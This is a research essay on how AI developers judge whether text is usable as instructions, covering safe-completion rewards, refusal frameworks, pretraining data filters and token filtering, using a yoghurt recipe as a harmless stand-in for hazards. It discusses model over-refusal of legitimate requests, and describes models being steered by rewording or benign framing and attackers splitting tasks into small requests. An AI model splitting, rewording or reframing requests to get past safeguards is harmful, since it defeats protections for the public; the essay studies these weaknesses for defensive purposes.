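Completeness is not on this list, so the test is closer to the decisive-feature rule. The last two dimensions cover the cases Volokh worried about, in which a single fact or suggestion is enough.

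Like the 2025 *Model Spec*'s treatment of shoplifting, the policy allows a broad overview of criminal methods but not targeted or highly actionable help. If a user clearly says that they want to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

In training, one score from 0 to 1 measures how well an answer complies with the safety policy (s), and another measures how helpful it is (h). The model's reward is the product:

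r = h × s

Suppose yoghurt were forbidden. The full recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, also for a reward of 0. An outline that scored 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6, while the same outline with one or two temperatures added might score 0.9 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.45. The model therefore learns to stop before adding details that lower its safety score more than they raise its helpfulness score. Where it stops depends on the safety score, so any mistake in judging actionability becomes part of the model's behaviour.

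### The biology prompts and the human reviewers

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 620 prompts related to biological risk. Fully detailed answers to most of them could have been dangerous, but some prompts only sounded dangerous, which let the researchers check for needless refusals. In a controlled comparison of two similar models, the one trained with the new method was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and about half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

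OpenAI also compared how harmful GPT-5's and o3's unsafe biology answers were. An AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful. This comparison is weaker evidence for the method because the two models differ in many other ways.

The researchers checked the AI graders against human reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair. They had done well on other knowledge work but did not see OpenAI's policy, so they judged safety by their own standards. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

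Yuan and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed. They give error bars for the averages, but an average can be precise even when reviewers disagree about which answers are unsafe. Suppose each of two reviewers rates 90% of answers safe. If both rate the same 10% unsafe, their kappa is 1. If each rates a random 10% unsafe, they still agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is 0. The published average would be 90% in both cases, even though the second pair agreed on which answers were unsafe only by chance.

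The human review is therefore reasonable evidence that people prefer the newer models' answers. It does not show that different people would agree on what counts as "meaningful facilitation", a definition the reviewers were not trying to apply.

### Abstract answers and reworded questions

The new method assumes that a model can make an answer safer by making it more general. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. One AI model wrote the prompts, another checked them, and four computer science students confirmed that nearly all the dual-use prompts had both plausible benign uses and plausible malicious ones.

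The researchers gave the prompts to 20 AI models and sorted the answers to the dual-use versions by how the model had responded.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

Outright refusals made up the small remainder. Surprisingly, high-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an answer without procedural detail can still reveal how something works or where it is weak.

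However, the table does not show that an answer stays just as dangerous when it is made more abstract. The models may have given general answers to the riskiest questions and direct answers to the milder ones. A fairer test would compare an abstract and a detailed answer to the same question. The low figure for reframed answers is less surprising, because they addressed a safer question.

The results by type of task also pose a problem for any test that looks for instructions. The models stayed safe across all three versions of a task most often when the user wanted a plan or procedure, and considerably less often when the user wanted an explanation or troubleshooting. Models may have learned to be careful when a user seems to be asking for steps, and less careful when the user asks why something fails.

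The models' behaviour also changed with the wording. When the researchers asked each dual-use question in five ways, a model's answers were all safe for 53% of the questions, all unsafe for 21%, and mixed for the other 25%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because most of the models ran at settings where the same question can get a different answer each time. Either way, a model's answer to one wording is a poor guide to what it will reveal about the subject.

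The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the answers as safe or unsafe. On a sample of dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while one human typically differed from the others by 0.56. Most of its errors were in the same direction, so the percentages in the table could all be somewhat too high or too low. The test also covers harassment, fraud and privacy, so "unsafe" includes much milder harm than OpenAI's biology categories are meant to prevent. The result is a reason to doubt that conceptual overviews are always low risk, but it does not show that over half of biology overviews are dangerous.

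### A cybersecurity scheme that counts benefits

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often need the same text. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, therefore propose labelling each request for its likely benefit as well as its risk. Most of the team works at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks.

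| Dimension | What the annotator judges | Range of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer shows | Non-expert to expert with 10 or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
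| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

Cybersecurity experts developed these dimensions by looking for pairs of requests that had the same labels but seemed to deserve different treatment. Whenever they found such a pair, they revised the scheme.

One worked case starts with a request to check a private program for syntax errors, which contributes almost nothing to an attack. Checking for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also wants code that exploits those flaws, the contribution is "meaningful", and if the model must then find targets and attack them, it is nearly complete. The categories measure how much work remains for the attacker. This is similar to a test of completeness, but a response can count as a risk without containing the whole procedure.

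Another case compares two requests for a detailed guide to making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a type of network equipment. Established catalogues of attack techniques classify the two identically, and the six features would not distinguish them either, because the steps requested are equally detailed. Linder and colleagues, however, rate the Windows request as lower risk, less technically demanding and more common among legitimate users.

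Annotators ignore the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues found that three leading AI models refused a request with a malicious introduction but complied when a request for the same actions had a different introduction. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, makes the model refuse anyone who states a harmful aim. OpenAI's approach seems better on this point. Anyone can claim to be a defender, so that claim is weak evidence, but few people with a legitimate purpose claim to have a harmful one.

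Linder and colleagues give two main reasons for counting benefits. First, refusals hinder defenders, who test their own systems with the techniques that attackers use. Second, the benefits are spread over many users, while a few attacks cause most of the damage. A simple way to weigh benefits against harm is to compare the number of defenders who would ask, multiplied by the value each would get, with the number of attackers, multiplied by the increase in each one's chance of success and by the harm from a successful attack.

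For example, suppose an answer saves 1,000 defenders $200 each and makes one attacker one percentage point more likely to succeed in an attack that would do $10 million in damage. The benefit is $200,000 and the expected harm is $100,000. If the attack would do $1 billion in damage, the expected harm rises to $10 million and refusal is clearly better. This may be why a benefit term matters more for everyday cybersecurity than for pathogens that could kill very large numbers of people.

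Linder and colleagues do not do this calculation. They judge harm from a single answer but benefit across all users, which makes the two hard to compare, and they leave the final policy to each developer. The strictest of their three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It refuses a request to improve the settings that protect an organisation's internet domain and email, because the request has a "medium" risk label, even though it contributes almost nothing to an attack. The two looser policies allow it.

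The experts had only minor disagreements about contribution. However, Linder and colleagues call the labels for legitimate frequency "highly subjective", because people base them on their experience of the organisations they have worked in, and suggest using data on real requests instead. The experts also disagreed about whether one task called for an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner.

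The scheme shares a weakness with OpenAI's biology categories. An attacker can split a task into requests that each contribute very little, as happened in a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Linder and colleagues therefore think developers also need to monitor sequences of requests.

### The six features in code

A program that runs an electric yoghurt maker could contain the same procedure as the recipe, but the cues for the six features would work differently.

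| Feature | In the yoghurt program | Does the cue still help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | Heat, hold, cool, wait for the starter, incubate | Not much, because nearly every program has an order |
| Named materials and sources | The software libraries it needs and where to download them | Yes |
| Quantities | The size of the batch | Only sometimes, because most numbers in code are not amounts |
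| Conditions | 185°F, 115°F and 110°F, and the model of yoghurt maker | Yes, including the version of the equipment or software |
| Troubleshooting | A check that stops the program if the thermometer fails | Yes, though error messages also come from outside the program |
| Completeness | The program runs and the yoghurt sets | Yes, and somebody can test part of it by running the program |

Completeness changes the most, because a researcher can often run code safely on an isolated computer, while an annotator should not test a hazardous laboratory procedure. In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, an AI system gets credit only if its program breaks into a practice target and retrieves a hidden piece of text. A successful run is much better evidence that the program works than a rubric score is, although a filter could not run every piece of code it came across.

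The reference reader changes too. A novice with a good laboratory protocol still has to do the work by hand, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed. A working program can replace more of the reader's skill, because a novice may only have to start it and may not need to understand it. This is a good reason for Linder and colleagues to measure the expertise in the answer.

An AI agent can also run the program itself, so the user may never read any instructions. Linder and colleagues suggest adding a dimension to their five to distinguish writing code for a user from running it on the user's behalf, since the two can otherwise receive the same labels. OpenAI's cybersecurity policy already depends partly on who does the work. It allows a person to use the model to look for flaws in code, but restricts long, largely autonomous searches for flaws and attacks on other people's live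 systems.

Code can also stop working when its surroundings change. In one supervised test, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to write a working attack on a web browser, but experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An annotator who saw only the first program could not have known that it would fail against that release. The second program should also stop working on updated computers once the browser's makers fix the flaws it exploits.

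## Filters that remove hazardous documents from training data

A pretraining filter is a program that removes documents or passages from the text on which an AI model is first trained, so that the model has less chance to learn what they contain. OpenAI's monitor, by contrast, checks the answers of a model that has already learned the subject. The best-documented filters test mainly for a document's topic and hardly at all for whether anyone could follow it as instructions.

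### Anthropic's written categories

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness. The team deleted those that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest.

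The main classifiers relied on a written list of harmful categories. The team cites as an example a list that Sharma and colleagues wrote for chemical weapons. It covers any conversation about obtaining, making or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. A companion list of harmless categories includes school chemistry, laboratory safety and the chemistry of fermentation in food production. Nearly all the entries are topics. The closest thing to a test of actionability is an entry that counts "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons as harmless, with no guidance on how vague it has to be.

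Chen and colleagues needed labelled documents to compare classifiers but had none, so they used an AI model to write some. For the harmful examples, an unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the written categories, was also the best classifier, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model that the team trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

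This was probably an easy test. Both sets contained answers to exam questions, written by versions of the same model, so a classifier could score well by distinguishing the subjects of the two exams. Real training data also contains forum threads, patents and badly translated web pages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used the small classifier and tried adding the larger one as a second step. Filtering with both slightly raised the trained model's score on the WMDP questions, even though the combination should have been more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt. The second step may also have cleared documents that had no obvious weapons content but still taught the facts in the questions.

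The team therefore kept the small classifier alone. With it, the model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the team counts this as a reduction of a third:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The drop is larger than the margin of error, but the unfiltered model had learned so little about these subjects that the experiment is weak evidence of how a filter would affect a stronger model.

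Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of harmless knowledge, but they tested for it with MMLU, which may have missed some. Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons classifier, which screens chat rather than training data, wrongly flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. If a training-data filter makes similar mistakes, most of the damage will be to advanced chemistry. Graduate-level questions are harder to understand, but that doesn't make them more usable as instructions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the classifier's limited grasp of technical material, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

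### Labels from source papers in Deep Ignorance

Filtering is especially attractive to developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and alter such a model, so the developer cannot monitor its answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on such models and explains how its filters worked in far more detail than Anthropic does.

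The hazardous examples were 24,453 scientific papers gathered for WMDP, including those used to write its biology questions. The harmless examples included papers from a set of 66,360 on general biology. A paper therefore counted as hazardous because of its subject, whether or not a reader could have carried out anything in it.

O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on papers would miss the same knowledge in other formats, so they had an AI model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and multiple-choice exams. Each version kept the original's label. An exam based on a hazardous paper about a laboratory method was therefore labelled hazardous too, even though such an exam has no ordered steps and may have no quantities. Another AI model labelled a sample of web pages, with instructions to label borderline text hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about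 COVID.

The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 words and phrases. To build the list, an AI model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept terms that were common in the hazardous papers relative to the general ones.

| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
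|---|---|---|
| Papers and their rewrites | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by an AI model | 98.2% | 44.0% |

These figures imply the list flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the first row. The recall figures are probably too high for web pages, because the list had already flagged every page in the test. A hazardous page with none of the listed terms could not have counted as a miss.

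The list flagged 8.4% of the about 410 million documents in the main training collection. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on real training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. But they read some of the documents it removed from a smaller collection used for the last part of training. Some seemed to have been removed by mistake, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a text on monitoring droughts. Most of the removed documents they saw from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, also looked like mistakes.

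The second stage is a small classifier that scores the flagged documents. It can process only about 6,000 words at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They used the second stage only for the last part of training, which had a higher share of scientific text. The scores below are for WMDP biology questions that AI models could not guess from the answer choices alone.

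| Filter in the last part of training | Documents removed | Score on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.2% |
| Word list | 9.4% | 34.7% |
| Word list, then classifier | 5.0% | 33.9% |

The classifier nearly halved the number of removals without making the filter less effective on these questions. That is more encouraging than Anthropic's experience with a second step, although the word list was the only filter for the first 500 billion of the 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train each filtered model. The filters had little effect on general knowledge. The filtered models also still lacked hazardous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous papers, whereas other safeguards failed much sooner. They could still use hazardous information when somebody put it in the prompt.

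O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would need to define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour precisely, but they did not try to do so and used performance on WMDP as their target. Like Chen and colleagues, they therefore judged success with the same question set that had supplied their labels. That set mostly tests facts, and neither team tested whether the filtered model was worse at writing a procedure that someone could follow.

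### Two audits of filters in 2026

An August 2026 audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a filter catches in ordinary web text. The researchers used an existing classifier that scores documents for harm of any kind, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, rescore 975 documents that had scored 5. It rated only 2.7% (about 26 documents) as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false positives were domain ownership records, spam, source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle chemicals safely.

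The 2.7% figure makes the classifier look slightly worse than it was. Claude rated more than a third of the documents between 2 and 4, meaning possibly harmful but not severely so. The second opinion also came from an AI model, not people. The audit did not check documents the classifier had scored below 3, so it gives no estimate of recall.

Minder and colleagues could tolerate the low precision because they mainly used the classifier to choose which documents would get a short added commentary on values. The model can still learn from a harmless document that has an unnecessary comment. A filter that deleted everything with a score of 5 would have removed the safety data sheets.

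The other audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), examined four training-data filters and three programs that screen chatbot conversations. It covered social harms, such as hate speech and the removal of text about minority groups, not weapons. It also looked at how people make removal decisions. Two linguistics students each read 500 sentences from the web and decided whether to remove them. They agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46.

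Those two numbers imply chance agreement of about 72%, which two people would reach if each removed about one sentence in six at random. If the students did each remove roughly that many, each would have kept nearly half of the sentences that the other removed. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so agreement might be higher on ordinary text. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged.

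One of the filters was a list of sexual vocabulary. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, it flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A word list doesn't distinguish abuse of a group from writing about it, just as the biology list didn't distinguish a story about oil prices from a virology paper.

It is unclear whether people would agree more about which weapons documents to remove. The subject is narrower than social harm, which should help, but judging the documents takes technical knowledge that two linguistics students would not have.

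### Precision when hazardous documents are rare

Even a much better filter than these would mostly remove harmless documents. In the earlier example of a million documents, 100 of them hazardous, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 hazardous documents and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.94%. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, it could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless documents. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 84,000 documents per million. If only 100 of those million should have been removed, its precision would be about 0.1%, although O'Brien and colleagues were targeting a broader and more common kind of text.

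The assumption of 100 per million is not absurdly low. Minder and colleagues' classifier gave 1% of documents a score of 5, and Claude confirmed 2.7% of a sample of those, or about 270 documents per million overall. That figure covers every kind of severe harm, so instructions for weapons should be rarer.

Low precision matters less here than in a court or a journal, where a false positive can send someone to prison or block a publication. A developer with plenty of text can do without 1% of it, and O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% with little effect on general knowledge. But the losses are not spread evenly. If all 9,999 false positives came from a field with 20,000 documents in the collection, the filter would remove almost half of the material on that field.

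### What an actionability stage would add

A developer could use a topic filter to find suspicious documents and then check whether each one is usable as instructions. Suppose yoghurt were the hazard and the filter's word list were "yoghurt", "live cultures", "starter", "lactose" and "lactic acid". Any text with two of these terms would go to an actionability stage. That stage would remove texts with at least five of the six features and return the rest to the training data. The table applies this to the five earlier versions and a news item: "A supermarket has recalled 2,000 tubs of yoghurt with live cultures because of faulty lids."

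| Text | Listed terms | Word list | Actionability stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 2 | flags | restores |
| Outline | 2 | flags | restores |
| Recipe | 2 | flags | removes |
| Recipe with fault-finding | 3 | flags | removes |
| Lone temperature | 1 | keeps | not checked |
| News item | 2 | flags | restores |

The word list alone removes five texts, two of which would let a novice make yoghurt. With the extra stage, the filter removes only those two. The extra stage cannot catch anything the word list missed, such as the lone temperature.

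The same idea should help with many of the false positives in real collections. A story about oil prices contains many numbers but no procedure, and a page of spam contains no procedure either. Safety data sheets are harder because they name chemicals, give storage temperatures and list first-aid steps in order, so a checklist could score them highly. To restore them, the annotator would have to notice that the steps lead to safety and not to harm, which is again a question about the subject.

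Returning to the million documents, suppose the actionability stage correctly confirms 90% of the hazardous documents it receives.

| Harmless documents restored | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 86 | about 500 | 15% |
| 70% | about 86 | about 3,000 | 3% |

The lower row may be more realistic. Documents that resemble hazardous ones in topic are more likely than average to be laboratory protocols or technical manuals, which are full of genuine instructions for harmless work. In both cases, overall recall falls from 95% to about 86%.

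The lack of a rubric is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Dev and colleagues' graders had a rubric for each question, as did Anthropic's when it scored restricted answers, but nobody can write one for every document on the web, so the stage would have to judge completeness without one. Dev and colleagues paid about a third of a cent per answer to grade laboratory protocols with GPT-4.1. At that price, checking the 35 million or so documents that O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged in the main collection would cost about $115,000, though many documents are longer than those answers. By comparison, the computing contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

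The strongest reason to hesitate over an actionability stage is that an AI model can combine what it reads across millions of documents. A novice with only the yoghurt explanation cannot make yoghurt, but a model may learn a temperature from one text and the order of the steps from another. Restoring every explanatory paper would therefore return much of the knowledge that the topic filter was meant to remove. The WMDP scores would probably rise again, since an explanation can teach a fact as well as a protocol can.

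Testing for actionability makes sense if the developer wants to stop a model from repeating complete procedures it has read, and it would keep a lot of useful science in the training data. A topic filter has low precision but is the better choice for stopping a model from working out procedures itself. This second aim seems more important for capable models, which can often write a procedure they haven't seen.

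### Chunks and tokens

A filter that judges whole documents has to treat a textbook with one hazardous page the same as a manual that is hazardous throughout. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier looks at chunks, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous passage in a long text, but it still deletes the whole document. Long documents are also more likely to be removed by mistake. If each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 100,000-word book with 17 chunks has about a 16% chance of removal (1 − 0.99^17).

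Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, go much further and filter single tokens. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They tried to keep a model from learning medicine while letting it learn related subjects such as biology.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would take too long, so the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, and they found 600 patterns with a medical meaning. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to capture the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels because running the original tool on all the training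 data would have taken too much computation. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term.

The researchers tried two ways of keeping the model from learning the labelled tokens. In the first, the model still receives a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. In the second, a placeholder also replaces the token. The second was more effective and left the model only as good at medicine as one trained on unfiltered text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

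When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter noticeably weaker. They could compensate by removing more tokens, but this somewhat harmed everything else the model learned. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering tokens, so annotators would not necessarily have to mark every word.

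Token filtering could work with a test of actionability, although Rathi and Radford label tokens by topic. The quantities and conditions in a procedure are among the easiest features for annotators to mark. A filter that hid only those would leave the explanation of why milk sets, but would turn the start of the yoghurt recipe into "Heat … of pasteurised milk to … and hold it there for …", which is hardly more useful than the outline. This would automate the redaction that the bird flu board recommended in 2011, with similar weaknesses. A model might learn the missing numbers from another document, and anyone choosing which numbers to hide would need to know which ones are decisive.

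Rathi and Radford are cautious about using their method for dual-use text. They point out that the classifier finds tokens related to a body of knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would find the tokens that improve a dangerous ability. Some very useful tokens may not look related to the subject. For example, "hold it there for 10 minutes" in the yoghurt recipe contains no dairy science terms.

### Removable parts of a model

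Filtering also forces the developer to make one choice for all users. A model trained without virology documents cannot help a vaccine laboratory either. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that keeps the text in the training data and confines what the model learns from it.

The researchers add a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each dual-use category. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. The experiments had four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16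 versions of the model.

In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering out the text would have. The researchers measured this by how well the model predicted text, not by whether it could complete a task. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models.

Labelling mistakes do less harm with a module than with a filter. If someone wrongly puts a harmless protocol in the virology category, trusted users still benefit from it, whereas a filter would have deleted it for everyone. But someone still has to sort the text, and all four categories sort it by subject. A module for usable procedures on any subject would need labels for actionability, and it might not separate cleanly from general knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either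 filtering or modules to remove. Knowing how to carry out a procedure may be especially entangled, because much of it consists of understanding why each step works.

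## Passages on which the tests fail

A developer who wants to label text for actionability has to choose a test, and the tests give different results for some ordinary kinds of writing. Each of the seven passages below isolates one difficulty. All are about yoghurt, which again stands in for the hazard.

1. *The lone number.* "The milk must be no hotter than 115°F when the starter goes in."
2. *The outline.* This is the outline from the first example, which puts the steps in order and names the starter but gives no numbers.
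3. *The warning.* "If even a little live yoghurt gets into the milk, do not leave the milk near 110°F. It will set within about six hours."
4. *The pointer.* "The university's free yoghurt fact sheet gives every temperature and time, and explains what to do if a batch stays liquid."
5. *The court record.* "The witness heated a quart of milk to 185°F and held it there for 10 minutes. When it had cooled to 115°F, she whisked in ¼ cup of supermarket yoghurt with live cultures. She kept the jars at 110°F for eight hours, and by morning it had set."
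6. *The faulty recipe.* This is the plain recipe from the first example with one digit changed, so that the milk cools only to 155°F before the starter goes in. The heat kills the bacteria.
7. *The split recipe.* A baking page has "Hold the milk at 185°F for 10 minutes, then stand the pan in ice water until it reads 115°F." A shopping column has "Whisk ¼ cup of plain supermarket yoghurt with live cultures into a quart of cooled milk to start a new batch." The manual for a bread-proofing box has "For cultured milk, set the box to 110°F and leave the covered jars for 4 to 12 hours."

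The feature count catches a passage with at least five of the six features. The practical-assistance test comes from section 58, with home yoghurt-making as the crime. The enablement test allows reasonable experimentation but uses a novice as its reader, because a dairy technician could make yoghurt from nearly all of these passages. The rubric is the earlier list of seven topics, with a pass mark of three. The topic filter catches any text that contains at least two of the five yoghurt terms listed earlier.

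The verdicts are the author's own application of the tests. No court, patent office or AI company has ruled on these passages.

| Passage | Could a novice make yoghurt from it? | Feature count | Practical assistance | Enablement | Rubric | Topic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone number | No | 1, clears | Arguable | Clears | 1, clears | 1, clears |
| Outline | Perhaps, after a few spoiled batches | 2, clears | Arguable | Probably catches | 1, clears | 2, catches |
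| Warning | Probably | 0, clears | Probably clears | Probably catches | 3, catches | 1, clears |
| Pointer | Only after finding the fact sheet | 0, clears | Arguable | Clears | 0, clears | 1, clears |
| Court record | Yes | 4 or 5, arguable | Arguable | Catches | 7, catches | 2, catches |
| Faulty recipe | No | 5, catches | Probably catches | Catches, unless an expert spots the error | 6, catches | 2, catches |
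| Split recipe, each text alone | No | 2, 2 and 1, clears all | Clears all | Clears all | 3, 2 and 2, catches the baking page | 0, 2 and 0, catches the shopping column |
| Split recipe, joined | Yes | 5, catches | Probably catches | Catches | 7, catches | 2, catches |

The enablement test matches the second column best, but that is nearly circular, since both measure whether a reader could do the task. The other tests are meant to estimate this from evidence that is easier to get.

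### Where the tests disagree

The feature count gives the warning no points because it counts a value as a condition only when the value is tied to something the reader does, and the warning ties 110°F to something the reader should *not* do. A novice who did what it warns against would put some live yoghurt into milk, keep it warm for six hours and probably get thin yoghurt. The rubric flags the warning because it counts details regardless of the grammar around them. A judge would probably clear the warning, since a safety notice does not look designed to help anyone make yoghurt.

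The same cue gives inconsistent scores on the court record, because the witness, not the reader, heated the milk. An annotator who applies the cue literally scores the record 4 and clears it, while one who applies it more loosely scores it 5 and flags it. The practical-assistance test is also unclear here, because the testimony would help someone make yoghurt but looks like an ordinary trial record, which may not "call for an explanation". Under *Rice*, a newspaper that reported the testimony would not be liable, even though a novice could follow the testimony as easily as the recipe.

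Tests that look for details flag the faulty recipe. A biologist who noticed the mistake could clear it, which would be correct for a novice with nothing else to read. But a perfectly accurate test for novices would also clear the lone number. That number is the correction the faulty recipe needs, so a novice who had both could make yoghurt.

Whether the outline counts as usable instructions depends on how much trial and error the test allows. Enablement allows a few spoiled batches, but the feature count and the rubric allow none. The finding that AI models' high-level answers were often unsafe is a reason not to clear this kind of text automatically.

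A pointer to a source is only as dangerous as the source itself, and it adds more when the source is hard to find. Directions to a university fact sheet save a reader one search, while directions to an obscure forum might save months. Both could have the same wording, so a reviewer can't tell them apart from the passage alone, however carefully they read it.

### Classification by compilation

The US government has a rule for facts that are harmless individually but not together. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, published in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items. The compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. The Federation of American Scientists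 reported that the previous order had the same clause and that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

Under the usual standards, information can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it and it falls into a listed category, such as weapons of mass destruction. An official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that releasing it could cause. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

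The order therefore couldn't apply to three privately published kitchen texts, but its reasoning fits them well. Together, the texts contain four of the six features. The fifth, completeness, is missing from each text and appears only when somebody combines them.

Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, argued against compilation rules of this kind in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which he based on a 1992 article. He argued that an adversary who can get the pieces can also put them together, so classifying only the assembled version protects nothing. He relies on what the US Department of Energy's guides call the keystone principle, under which nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. On this view, if seemingly harmless items combine into a secret, somebody has probably misjudged one of them.

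Quist makes an exception for compilers who add expertise of their own, for example by selecting the reliable figures from a mass of data. What they add may itself deserve classification. This exception could cover a great deal of dangerous compiling, because even someone who only copies out three texts about milk has supplied the knowledge that those three, out of millions, belong together.

Quist also argues that items that each do no damage when released must do no damage together, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. That doesn't work for instructions, since each third of the yoghurt recipe is useless to a novice but together they are a recipe. His standard for judging single items deals with this better, because it requires officials to assume that the recipient is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related information already released. By that standard, the last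 yoghurt text released would be the dangerous one, because it would complete the recipe.

It can also be hard to say when a compilation is complete enough to classify. Quist criticises guidance that classified "substantially complete" lists of equipment. Quist also cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, but nobody had settled whether to classify a list of 23 or 499.

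In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for resource ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings for any single unit were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the ratings, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. The appeals court reversed the order, accepting the Army's arguments that it had always treated the information as classified and that compiling the ratings made them more sensitive.

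### Judging one passage at a time

A passage-level test could catch a split recipe if annotators judged what each passage adds to everything already published, as Quist's standard requires. But they would then need to know the rest of the collection, and they could not compare every combination, because a million documents contain about 170 quadrillion sets of three (1,000,000³ / 6).

Filtering by topic first doesn't solve this. A word list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used would flag about 84,000 documents in a million, which can still be combined into about 100 trillion sets of three. It would also miss part of the recipe, since the baking page and the manual contain none of the yoghurt filter's terms.

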